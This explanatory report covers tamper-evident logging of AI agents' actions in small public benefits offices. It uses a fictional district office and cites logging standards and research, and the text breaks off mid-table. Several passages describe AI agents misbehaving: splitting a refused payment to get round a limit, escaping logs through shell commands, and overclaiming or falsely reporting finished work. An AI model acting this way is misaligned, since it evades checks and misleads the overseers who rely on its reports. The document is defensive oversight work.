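# Keeping tamper-evident logs of AI agents' actions in public institutions with few resources

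## What an action log has to prove

An action log is an ordered record of an AI agent's actions that an organisation keeps so that somebody can check the agent's work later. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by changing files, sending messages or ordering payments. A system that opens a housing benefit claimant's file, amends the rent and releases the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules is not. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals, act autonomously and affect their environment. It warns that, without safeguards, they can take discretion away from officials and weaken established lines of accountability.

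The companies that build AI agents employ engineers to watch them, but a ministry, local council or benefits agency that runs one may have nobody for that job. If a claimant's payments stop, or 300 payments turn out to have gone to one bank account, the people who must explain it may have little more than the log. Whether that is enough depends on what someone chose to record months earlier and whether anyone could have changed it since.

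### Why a small office may run a capable agent

Many public bodies are buying AI systems before they can check them. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which covers mostly rich countries, reports that 27 of 36 use AI in public services but only 11 audit it after deployment. In the United States, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, more than half of federal agencies plan pilots with agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework. Poorer states are interested too. Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to give public servants Google's Gemini Enterprise tools. Sibanda's *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services* (2026) reports that the minister for social welfare wants AI to cut administrative delays and get assistance to vulnerable people on time. The minister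 was stating an intention about AI in general, but the satisfaction survey he cited lists resource constraints among the government's problems, and these will remain after the software is installed.

Offices with little money can get such software because of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through their own interfaces. Some governments already run open-weight models on their own systems. According to the OECD, they do this because it gives them control over data and security, lets them adapt the model to local languages and procedures, and makes them less dependent on a single vendor.

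Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

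Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months, also for cyber tasks alone. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that export controls and tighter defences against copying could widen the gap to nine months. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that they do so by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would turn Raschka's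 93 days into about six months.

For an office that has to keep a log, the disagreement between three months and nine matters less than it might seem, because either way the office can have a system that would have been at or near the frontier within the past year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It would be unwise to assume that an agent built on such a model could not find and edit a log kept as a text file.

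Hardware is a more serious objection, because the best open-weight models do not fit on an office computer. Tom's Hardware gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests: 65 for the leading closed model, 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 20 for Qwen 3.8-27B, one of the smaller models that people can often run on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, but these scores are a reason not to rely on that finding now. A poor office with a capable agent will probably rent computing power or use a ministry's. Renting can be cheap. AISI priced a very long test run at roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

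Open weights also change who holds the records. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers permanently lose those options once the weights are public, and that a privately hosted model sends no data back to them. This helps protect claimants' privacy, but it also means that no outside company has a record of what the agent was asked and answered, so the office's log may be the only one.

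### An office with little to spend

*Use Logging on Government Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's guidance for state and local governments, lists limited cybersecurity staffing and legacy systems among their difficulties. Its advice still depends on an IT team to turn on logging across servers and devices, collect the logs in one place, set alerts and train staff to read them. In an office without such a team, either nobody reads the log or one person both runs the system and checks it.

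The other shortages also weaken the log as evidence. Where several people share a password, the log shows which account was used but not who used it. A power cut can leave the last record half written, and an old computer may restart with the wrong time, making later records appear to come before earlier ones. When a small disk fills up, the software may overwrite the oldest records or stop logging altogether, often without anyone noticing. Poor filing does harm more slowly. If staff cannot find the paper application, they cannot check whether the agent entered the right rent.

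This example uses a fictional district benefits office and invented figures. Eleven people work there and serve 8,000 households. Their agent takes 5,000 actions each working day, or 1.25 million over a year of 250 working days. On a typical day it looks things up 3,600 times, changes case files 600 times, sends 400 messages to claimants and orders 400 payments. The ministry rents a server in the capital to run the agent's open-weight model. The program that turns the model's output into actions runs on a single server in a cupboard at the office, which also stores the case files and the log. That server has about 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and the power fails about twice a week.

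A contractor installed the program and gave it the administrator account because everything worked the first time with that account. Three clerks and a technician who visits one day a fortnight know its password. Payment orders go to the national treasury, which carries them out and keeps its own list.

### Unchanged records and missing records

Each entry in the log is an action record, which describes one action with its time, target and result, such as "Tuesday 09:14:07, changed bank account number, case 20417, accepted". A transcript is much longer because it holds the full text of the agent's inputs and outputs and any reasoning it displays. The transcript may help explain why the agent changed the account number, but it is weaker evidence that the number changed, because an agent can wrongly report that it has done something. The action record shows whether the case-file system accepted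 or rejected the change.

A log has integrity if the records the office holds are unchanged since the program wrote them, and it is complete if every action that mattered was recorded. Suppose the agent orders 400 payments on Tuesday, but the log contains only 397 payment records. If all 397 are unchanged, even the best integrity check will pass. Only a comparison with the treasury's list will reveal the missing three. That list is an independent record, meaning a record of the same actions that another party makes and holds.

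*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what makes an agent's conduct checkable, makes the same distinction. It separately measures what share of the relevant actions appear in the record (coverage), how many of the necessary details survive for each action (fidelity), and how well the record resists silent alteration (integrity). If the district office logs 4,950 of its 5,000 actions, its coverage is 99 per cent. If each record has only two of the five details that an investigator needs, its fidelity is 40 per cent, and the investigator learns that the agent changed a case file without learning which one. The paper calls integrity foundational because nobody can rely on the rest without it. That is right, but an office can also keep perfect integrity over a log with almost nothing in it.

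The usual tool for checking integrity is a hash, a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data and that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the input is one action record or a year's log. If someone alters a digit of a bank account number in a record, the new hash will not match the old one. This check works only if that person could not also replace the old hash. In a hash chain, each hash is calculated from its own record and the previous hash. If a witness keeps a dated copy of the latest hash where the agent cannot change it, that one copy is enough to check every record up to that point.

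A tamper-evident log lets whoever checks it detect a later change, but does not necessarily prevent one. A tamper-proof log would be one that nobody could change, and a small office should distrust anyone who offers to sell it one. Whoever has the administrator password can delete the file, and whoever has the key to the cupboard can carry off the disk. A tamper-evident log works like the numbered plastic seal on a ballot box. Someone can cut the seal with scissors but cannot put the same seal back. The cut seal does not show which ballots changed or who changed them. A failed hash check has the same limit, and the office needs a second copy of the log to recover the original.

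Tamper-evident logging needs little computing power. Nian and colleagues tested a system that checks each action before it happens and writes a tamper-evident record, and the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. At 5,000 actions a day, that adds up to about 42 seconds, and presumably more on an old server. But only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, so an office should not assume that the agent it has bought includes them.

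### Noticing, reconstructing, proving

An office may want a log to notice misbehaviour, reconstruct it afterwards, or prove it to outsiders. A log that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

A log helps an institution notice a problem only if someone reviews it promptly. CISA distinguishes logging, the automatic recording of events, from monitoring, the review of those records by hand or with software for signs of trouble. In one of its exercises, a team simulated an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation, and the defenders discovered the intruders only after log data revealed suspicious activity. The district office cannot read every record, because at ten seconds each, one day's 5,000 actions would take a clerk nearly fourteen hours. It needs a short extract, such as every change of bank account followed by a payment within a day, and someone assigned to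 review it. The extract must reach that person before the agent or anyone else can alter it. Elaborate protection against changes made years later adds little for this purpose.

Reconstruction means working out after an incident what the agent did, in what order and with what effect. It depends less on speed and far more on detail, including detail about failed actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent tried to get around the rule. The benefits office could have the same problem with payments. If the treasury refuses any single payment above 500, and the agent responds to a refusal at 900 by sending two payments of 450, a log of only successful actions would show two ordinary payments.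 Transcripts are the most useful records for reconstruction, but they also fill the disk and copy claimants' private details into another file.

An action log has to be credible to people with no reason to trust the office, such as an auditor or a court. They must consider that the office itself may have altered the records, perhaps to blame the agent for a clerk's mistake. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained; and signed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but others can check it, so a third party can verify signed records without relying on the system that made them. Storing the key on a server that the agent administers removes this benefit.

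Even an unaltered log may not show an auditor whether an agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues point out that checking records against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the records are not enough to decide. Suppose a supervisor must approve every change of bank account before the next payment. If the log has no field for approvals and nothing else in it bears on them, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent followed that rule on any occasion, however many intact records it holds.

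The auditor will also want to know who was responsible. This can mean tracing an action from the system that carried it out, through the agent, to the person who instructed or approved it. In the district office, every record names the administrator account. A judge could accept that the bank account number in case 20417 changed at 09:14:07 on Tuesday but still not know whether the agent or one of the four people who know the password changed it.

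## Assessing what records the office can keep

The district benefits office could have found most of the weak points in its records before the agent arrived by trying to explain past actions from its own files, which would have taken one person a day or two. Suppose the manager picks ten changes of bank account that clerks made last month. For each one, the technician looks for the person who made the change, the time, the claimant's signed request and the account that received the next payment. The case-file system shows the time and the new account number for all ten changes, but it identifies who made them only by a login that several clerks share. Four of the ten signed requests are missing from the filing cabinet.

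Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage. But the agent changes case files 600 times a day, and if four requests in ten really are missing, nobody can check about 240 of those changes against what the claimant asked for. The agent also makes changes faster than clerks can look for the paper.

The assessor next lists every system that might record the agent's actions. In this office these are the program that carries out the actions, the case-file system, the message service, the server's own event log and the treasury's list of payments. For each one, the assessor needs to know what it records today, under whose name, how soon it overwrites its oldest entries and who can delete entries. It is better to check this by opening the file and looking for an entry from yesterday than by reading the manual, because the manual describes what the software can record and the contractor may have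 switched some of it off.

CISA gives similar advice to much larger bodies in its Logging Reference Architecture, a planning guide for US federal agencies published in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA wants every decision about what to collect and keep to be based on a concrete question that somebody will need to answer during an incident. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, lists the guide's five planning questions. His firm sells assessments based on the guide, so he has a reason to stress how much work it involves, but the questions are sensible. An agency asks what the log is for, what data that purpose needs, how the data will travel from collection to storage, what will protect them, and how anyone will know that the whole arrangement works. A small office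 is most likely to skip the last question, because a log file that grows every day appears to be working.

### What an audit of 23 American agencies found

*Cybersecurity* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for the US Congress, shows how far even well-funded public bodies can fall short of logging rules. The rules it examined followed the SolarWinds attack, in which foreign hackers broke into a company whose network software much of the federal government used. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues rules to agencies, set out four tiers of logging in August 2021, from 0 to 3, and gave agencies two years to reach tier 3.

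GAO worked on the audit from January 2022 to December 2023. It interviewed officials at 24 large agencies, collected their documents and analysed their answers to a questionnaire. It left the Department of Defense, which the rules did not cover, out of the logging assessment and used OMB's information to classify the other 23 agencies. The results therefore measure compliance with a written standard, which is slightly different from measuring whether an investigator could have used the logs.

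By the deadline, the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had reached tier 3. No agency was at tier 2, and three were at tier 1, including the Social Security Administration, whose work is most like the district office's. The other 17 were at tier 0, which OMB labelled "not effective".

An agency stayed at tier 0 until every one of its systems met the tier 1 requirements. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98 per cent of those requirements and was still rated tier 0. The 17 agencies at tier 0 may therefore have had useful logs, but all of them had gaps in the records that OMB considered most critical, and an investigator may well need the missing records.

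Officials at 17 of the 23 agencies blamed a shortage of money or other resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with their technology, including old systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency collected more than 7 terabytes of log data a day and estimated that the rules would require 70. Another expected to need a team three times as large to manage the extra data. A third agency estimated that the work would take more than nine years unless it got money for contractors.

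The agencies that succeeded had mostly started early. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before OMB issued its rules, while the National Science Foundation credited close cooperation with its supplier and a better licence. Many of the agencies that failed on logging were doing reasonably well at other defences. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 agencies reported that they had put software for detecting attacks on at least 80 per cent of their computers. Installing a security product seems to be easier than finding storage for years of records and staff to manage them.

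The storage problem that federal agencies face mostly does not apply to a district office. One agency in GAO's report collected over 13 billion log entries a day, which took up almost 15 terabytes, or a little over a kilobyte each. At that size, the benefits office's 5,000 action records would take up about 6 megabytes a day and 1.4 gigabytes a year, and its server has 100 gigabytes free. Transcripts are far bigger. Federal agencies have to log thousands of machines because an intruder could enter through any of them, whereas the office can begin by logging one program on one server.

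The shortage of people does apply to the office, and is more severe there, because an agency that needs to triple its logging team already has a team, while the office has a technician one day a fortnight. Old equipment is a problem for both. The audit covers some of the richest public bodies in the world, so it doesn't show how often poor offices fail. But it is a good reason to be sceptical when a ministry sends every district a long list of logging requirements with a deadline and no money.

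Progress since then is hard to judge. GAO made one recommendation about logging to each of 19 departments and agencies, and in May 2026 it still listed all 19 as open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them. Some agencies may have improved their logs without satisfying GAO, and by then the standard itself was being phased out.

### The standard that replaced it

On 22 May 2026, OMB withdrew the 2021 logging rules. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) explained that keeping vast amounts of log data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. He told them to concentrate on spotting suspicious activity as it happens and investigating it afterwards. He also shortened how long they must keep logs. According to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements,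 Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, the old baseline was 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage, while logs must now be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

The change left a gap of about three months, because CISA did not publish its detailed guide until 20 August. CyberScoop found one observer who praised the new memo and an analyst who questioned the harm of cancelling the old rules before all the new ones were in place. A ministry that revises its own logging rules could avoid such a gap by keeping the old ones in force until the new ones are ready.

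The new standard scores each information system on five elements, from Level 0 to Level 4:

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of machines on a central list | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily |
| Share of listed machines with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of required logging that produces alerts | under 50% | 50–70% | 70% or more |
| How long logs last | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months, 3 of them searchable |
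| Care of the logs | stored | encrypted in storage | encrypted in storage and transit, regularly hashed |

Agencies must report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency with 98 per cent of its systems ready can now say so. This removes the main complaint about the old tiers. Within a single system, however, the lowest of the five scores still determines its level, so a system that keeps excellent logs for only five months is at Level 0.

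For an office with an AI agent, the order of the levels is a bigger concern than the scoring. Regular hashing appears only at Level 3, which agencies have until July 2027 to reach, 320 days after CISA published the guide. A system could therefore pass Level 2 even if nobody would notice someone rewriting its logs. That order may suit a federal agency whose first problem is that half its computers record nothing. But the district office has one important log, which its agent can edit, and hashing that log takes few resources. Such an office should start hashing immediately and finish listing its equipment later.

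Vought's minimum requirements are more useful to a small office than the levels. Every log needs consistently accurate times, so clocks must be set from a traceable source. Agencies must also be able to tell which identity carried out an operation, which items it opened, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's access rights changed. The district office doesn't meet the requirements for time and identity, because its clock is unreliable and its administrator account is shared. The technician could probably fix both in one visit by giving the agent a separate account and setting the server to correct its clock over the network whenever it restarts.

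### Why logs are missing when somebody needs them

An agency may lack a log because its software licence doesn't include it, even if nobody there chose to do without it. In 2024, after a six-month pilot with CISA and other US government bodies, Microsoft gave federal agencies wider access to its audit logs, whatever level of licence they held. Until then, some agencies had lacked certain records because they had bought a cheaper version of the product. CISA also reported that Microsoft would raise the default time for which it kept logs from 90 days to 180. An agency that had kept the 90-day default and discovered an intruder after four months would have found the first month's records gone. CISA says suppliers should provide good audit logs at no extra charge, but an office about to sign a contract should ask which logs its licence leaves out and when the supplier deletes the others.

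Other logs exist but are no use for an investigation. Help Net Security gives CISA's examples: the data arrive too late, lack important details, carry unreliable times, or survive only as summaries that prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate. In the benefits office, a summary might read "Tuesday: 400 payments, total 61,250". A manager could use it to check whether the agent was busy, but it wouldn't help anyone find out why one household received nothing.

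Barmettler adds a less obvious fault, in which the software that reads the log gradually stops matching the software that writes it. Suppose an update to the office's case-file system renames the field for a new bank account number. The daily list of account changes still relies on the old name, so it comes out empty. For weeks, the clerk who reviews the list concludes each day that no accounts changed. An assessor can catch this by making a harmless change to a test case and checking that it appears on the list.

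People also destroy records on purpose, as when Malawian officials deleted payments from the government's accounting system in 2013. An assessment can identify who is able to destroy records, though not who will. In many small offices, everyone who knows one password is able to.

### Tamper-evident records that governments already keep

A government with little money can still keep tamper-evident records. Several already do so on a large scale, for taxes and for exchanging data, and their experience shows what tends to go wrong.

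The most familiar examples are electronic fiscal devices, which countries including Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda require many businesses to use for sales tax. The device, or equivalent software, numbers each sale, signs the receipt and reports the sale to the tax authority. A shopkeeper who later alters the shop's own books cannot alter the authority's copy, but the device cannot record a sale that the shopkeeper never enters. Rwanda made the devices compulsory for businesses registered for value-added tax from 2013. In 2024 it began paying shoppers part of the tax on purchases for which they obtained a proper receipt, which suggests that some traders were still not issuing them. In terms of an action log, the devices protect the integrity of entries well, but completeness depends on someone outside the shop having a reason to check.

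X-Road protects messages between public bodies. Estonia has used it since 2001, and other countries, including Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia, have built their own systems on it. Each organisation runs a gateway, called a security server, which signs its outgoing messages. The gateways at both ends log the exchange and obtain timestamps from a separate service. If one organisation later denies sending a request, the other can produce a signed and dated copy.

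Somebody must renew the certificates behind the signatures before they expire and move old logs elsewhere before they fill the disk. If a gateway cannot reach the timestamp service for too long, it stops exchanging messages, because there would be no proof of when it sent them. That is defensible for a land registry, but in an office that pays people's rent and loses power twice a week, a logging fault could delay 400 payments. The office has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop when logging fails. For payments it probably should, provided a clerk can still issue urgent ones by hand.

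Since April 2023, India has required companies that keep their accounts on a computer to use software that records every change, with its date, in an edit log that nobody can switch off. The government postponed the rule twice before it took effect. Each year, the company's auditor must check the log and state whether it ran all year and whether there were signs of tampering. The rule does not prescribe hashes or signatures.

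In those statements, auditors have reported companies whose software logged every change staff made through its normal screens but missed changes an administrator made directly in the database. If the district office's case-file system has the same gap, the agent could use its administrator account to change a bank account number in the database, and the system's own history would still show the old one. The assessor can check for this gap by asking the technician to alter a test case directly in the database and then looking at the case's history.

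An office may already use one of these systems without thinking of it as a log. If its payment orders reach the treasury through a gateway that signs and stores them, the treasury has a signed and dated copy of each order as well as its own list. The assessor should find out how long the treasury keeps those copies and whether it would release them to a district office that asked.

### A checklist for a small office

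CISA wrote the Logging Reference Architecture for federal agencies, but *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA also encourages state, local and tribal governments to measure their own logging against the guide. Help Net Security describes two of the guide's appendices as free assessment tools. One tests whether an organisation has thought through the decisions in its logging plan. The other tests whether the plan works in practice by checking whether the logs are usable, timely and detailed enough, whether their protections work, and whether anyone would notice if logging got worse.

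The full guide covers cloud services, industrial equipment and security operations centres, most of which a district office will never have, but its test of a good plan still applies. According to Barmettler, a team should be able to build the logging system from the plan without guessing at any major decision. For the benefits office, that means two or three pages from which a replacement technician could set up the same log.

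CISA also gives away a tool called Logging Made Easy, which gathers event records from an organisation's computers and displays them on dashboards. CISA lists other help too, including regional advisers and grants, though the grants are for American state, local and tribal governments. The software is free, but someone has to install it, keep it running and look at the dashboards. It could show that someone logged in to the administrator account at two in the morning, but it could show that the agent changed the account number in case 20417 only if the agent's program had recorded the change. It is probably too much for the district office, though a ministry that ran it for twenty district offices might find it worthwhile.

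The tests below are based on CISA's questions. A manager and a technician could carry them out in about two days, ideally during a trial run before the agent handles real cases. The last column gives the results for the fictional district office.

| Question | Test | What the district office finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the log for? | Write down three questions that a claimant, an auditor and a minister might ask after an incident. Name the record that answers each. | No record shows who approved a change of bank account. |
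| Does it record everything? | Compare one day's payments in the log with the treasury's list. | The log has 397 payments and the treasury has 400. |
| Is there enough detail? | Give ten records to someone from another office and ask what happened. | The reader can follow the actions but cannot tell whether the agent or a person took them. |
| Can anyone get round it? | Change a test case directly in the database, then look at its history. | The history does not show the change. |
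| Are the times right? | After the next power cut, compare the server's clock with a phone. | The clock is 40 minutes slow. |
| Who can delete it? | List every person and program with the necessary access. | Three clerks, the technician and the agent can. |
| Would anyone notice if it stopped? | Switch logging off for an afternoon of the trial run and tell nobody. | The technician notices nine days later. |
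| Can staff find old records? | Ask for one action from three months ago and time the search. | It takes two hours, and only the technician knows how. |
| Who is responsible? | Name the person who reviews the log, and whoever does it when that person is ill. | The office has named nobody. |

Some of these failures can wait, such as a slow search, or a clock that is 40 minutes slow if somebody writes down the error and corrects it. The office should fix three others before the agent handles payments: the agent can delete its own log, nobody notices when logging stops, and nobody has explained the three payments that appear only on the treasury's list. The first two would let any later failure go unseen. The third may have an innocent cause, such as a power cut during a log write, but the office should identify it before the agent starts paying real claimants.

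## Choosing which actions to record

The technician traces the three missing payments to a power cut. The office's program recorded an order only after the treasury replied, and the server went down while the program was waiting for replies to three orders. Where and when an office records an action affects what it can find out later.

### Where an office can record an action

To pay a claimant, the model on the ministry's server writes a tool call, a structured request such as "pay 152.00 on case 20417". The program in the office turns this into a payment order and sends it over the network to the treasury. The agent then reports to a clerk that it has made the payment. An office could record the action at any of these points, or in the operating system of the server that runs the program.

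| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own account | What the agent reports having done, and its stated reasons | Whatever the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
| The program that passes on tool calls | Each request, its details and the reply | Anything that happens inside a script or another program that the agent starts |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose of an event and the claimant it concerned |
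| The network | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Encrypted content, and everything that happens within one machine |
| The system acted upon | What took effect, such as a payment | Requests that never arrived, and usually the reason for those that did |

The district office should start by recording actions in the program that passes on tool calls, because its records can name cases and amounts that a clerk will recognise. This method is weak when the agent has general-purpose tools. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can escape this kind of logging with a single shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. The record might read "ran update script, succeeded" when the script had changed 300 case files. The office can close much of this gap by giving the agent narrow tools, such as one that changes a rent and another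 that orders a payment, and no command line.

Recording in the operating system would catch the script's changes but not explain them. AgentSight tries to explain them by reading the model's messages before encryption and matching them, partly by timing, with the system events that follow. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9 per cent. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that this matching fails when an unrelated program finishes the work hours later. Their tool labels each file the agent writes, so an investigator can connect later events to that file. The tool slowed work by up to 8 per cent, and they have not yet measured how often the labels are wrong. Either tool would probably need a specialist to install it and interpret the results, so a district office should leave them to the ministry.

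Network records add little here because the program and the case files are on the same server, so the agent's 600 daily changes to the files never cross the network. The treasury's list is better evidence that money moved than anything the office records itself. But unless the treasury also lists the orders it refuses, its list would not show whether the agent had split a refused payment into two smaller ones.

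### Why the agent's own account cannot serve as the log

The short report an agent usually writes at the end of a task can leave out most of what it did, so it is a poor substitute for a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logged actions in a collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of what the agent had done, and a second model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

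No summary can list everything, so the false statements are more worrying than those figures. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent claimed to have sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such action. The researchers gave no reliable rate for false claims, because the model they used to judge the claims often disagreed with their own reading. They found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to describe the plan instead of the work. A benefits agent's report could likewise list checks that the agent was supposed to make but skipped.

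In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents falsely present a review of files as complete. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check code before its release, and counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it had reached the model. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 65 to 85 per cent among the four open-weight models. In a separate experiment with six closed models, the more capable ones were no more likely to disclose unfinished work.

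The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are not a reliable guide to routine payments. But an agent that has to read forty supporting documents before deciding a claim is doing work much like those tasks.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that ordinary users reported, also found agents misrepresenting what they had done, in 679 cases (10.3 per cent). People who complain are not a fair sample of all users, but these failures occurred outside a laboratory.

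An office can prevent some false reports at little expense by telling the agent plainly when a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool did not work, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the instructions. Agents that were told plainly that the tool had failed reported the failure honestly. If the treasury does not answer, the office's program should therefore tell the agent "no reply, payment not confirmed" instead of passing on a blank page.

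An agent's report can be wrong even when the agent doesn't mean to deceive. The model that chooses the actions also writes the report, so if it mistakes a blank page for a successful payment, it will probably report a successful payment too. The office should keep the report and check it against the log, but shouldn't use it as a replacement for the log.

### The fields of an action record

On Tuesday afternoon the agent pays housing benefit to the household in case 20417, whose bank account number it changed that morning. This is the complete record of the payment:

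| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence number | Is a record missing? | 318,442 |
| Time | When did this happen? | 17 November 2026, 14:05:33, UTC+2 |
| Agent and settings | Which agent, set up how? | Benefits agent 2.1, settings 14 |
| Model | Which model chose the action? | Version 3.0, as reported by the ministry's server |
| Authority | Who or what allowed it? | Award approved by clerk 3; account change in record 315,610, approval: none |
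| Action | What did the agent do? | Ordered a payment of 152.00 |
| Target | To whom, or to what? | Case 20417, account ending 7731 |
| Result | What did the other system reply? | Treasury accepted, reference T-88213 |
| Transcript hash | Is this the original transcript? | 64 characters, beginning 41be |
| Previous hash | Has anyone changed an earlier record? | 64 characters, beginning 9f3a |

The first eight fields are the minimum for any log. The program has to fill them in from the tool call, the case-file system and the treasury's reply, without asking the agent. If the agent supplied the name of the approver, the authority field would only repeat the agent's claim. A clerk can use the treasury's reference to find the same payment on the treasury's list. The word "none" shows an auditor that no supervisor approved the change of account, whereas an empty field could mean that nobody had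 checked.

The entry "settings 14" can be short because the program writes the settings out in full only when they change, in a separate entry that lists the model's instructions, the tools it may use and the person who approved the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that approvals belong in the same trail as technical details. It defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people accountable for them. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to search configuration files, several other systems and email threads to learn which version was running and who had approved it.

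This problem is harder for the district office, because the ministry could replace the model on its server without telling anyone in the district. The office's program can only record the version the server reports. The manager should ask the ministry for a dated notice of every model change and enter each notice in the log.

A record written after the treasury replies would still have missed the three payments in the power cut. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif added this requirement in August, after people who had built software on the first version pointed out that a log written afterwards cannot prove that a check stopped anything. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires one record before any movement of money and another with the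 outcome.

An office that loses power twice a week has a simpler reason to record actions before taking them. Just before the payment above, the program writes entry 318,441, "about to pay 152.00 on case 20417". If the server then goes down, the technician sees that the entry has no recorded result and asks the treasury about that payment. Without the entry, the agent might restart, find no sign of the payment and pay the household twice. For payments alone, this adds 400 short entries a day.

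The office can record all 5,000 actions because the records are small. Look-ups need records even though they change nothing, because an agent that opens the files of people whose cases it isn't handling may be breaching their privacy, and staff could discover this only from those records. Failed attempts need records too. Sharif's five outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied by a rule, and passed to a person or a higher-authority agent. Keeping timeout separate from failure is useful because after a timeout nobody yet knows whether the treasury has paid. The program should also record when it starts and stops, and when a clerk overrules the agent.

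### Action records and transcripts

The transcript for case 20417 might show that the agent had read a letter asking for the change of account. Action records are quicker to use for most questions that aren't about the agent's reasons, since a clerk can sort a month of them by account to find many payments going to the same account.

Sharif estimates that an action record takes 500 to 2,000 bytes. If the model reads 3,000 words of case notes and benefit rules before it acts, the transcript of that action takes roughly 20 kilobytes.

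Those case notes may mention a claimant's illness, debts or children. Action records expose less, though they still contain personal data. A payment record needs only the last four digits of the account number, since the treasury holds the full number. When an agent changes an account number, the record should include both the old and new numbers in full, because the office may need the old one to undo the change.

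*NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026; NHE stands for "non-human entity") proposes another format, which offers a sensible compromise. For each entry, the operator decides whether to keep the content in full, only as a hash, or not at all. The district office can store transcripts separately and put only their hashes in the action records. An action record still passes its integrity check if the office later deletes the transcript, and an auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited a surviving transcript since it was hashed.

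### Proposals for a common format

Sharif and Ruvalcaba both published their formats as internet drafts. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months and, under its standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual document outside all of the IETF's publication streams. Both authors work for private companies. A product that "complies with the Agent Audit Trail" follows one person's proposal, which may be good but is not a standard.

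The drafts differ from each other and from what the district office needs:

| Information | Sharif | Ruvalcaba | District office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
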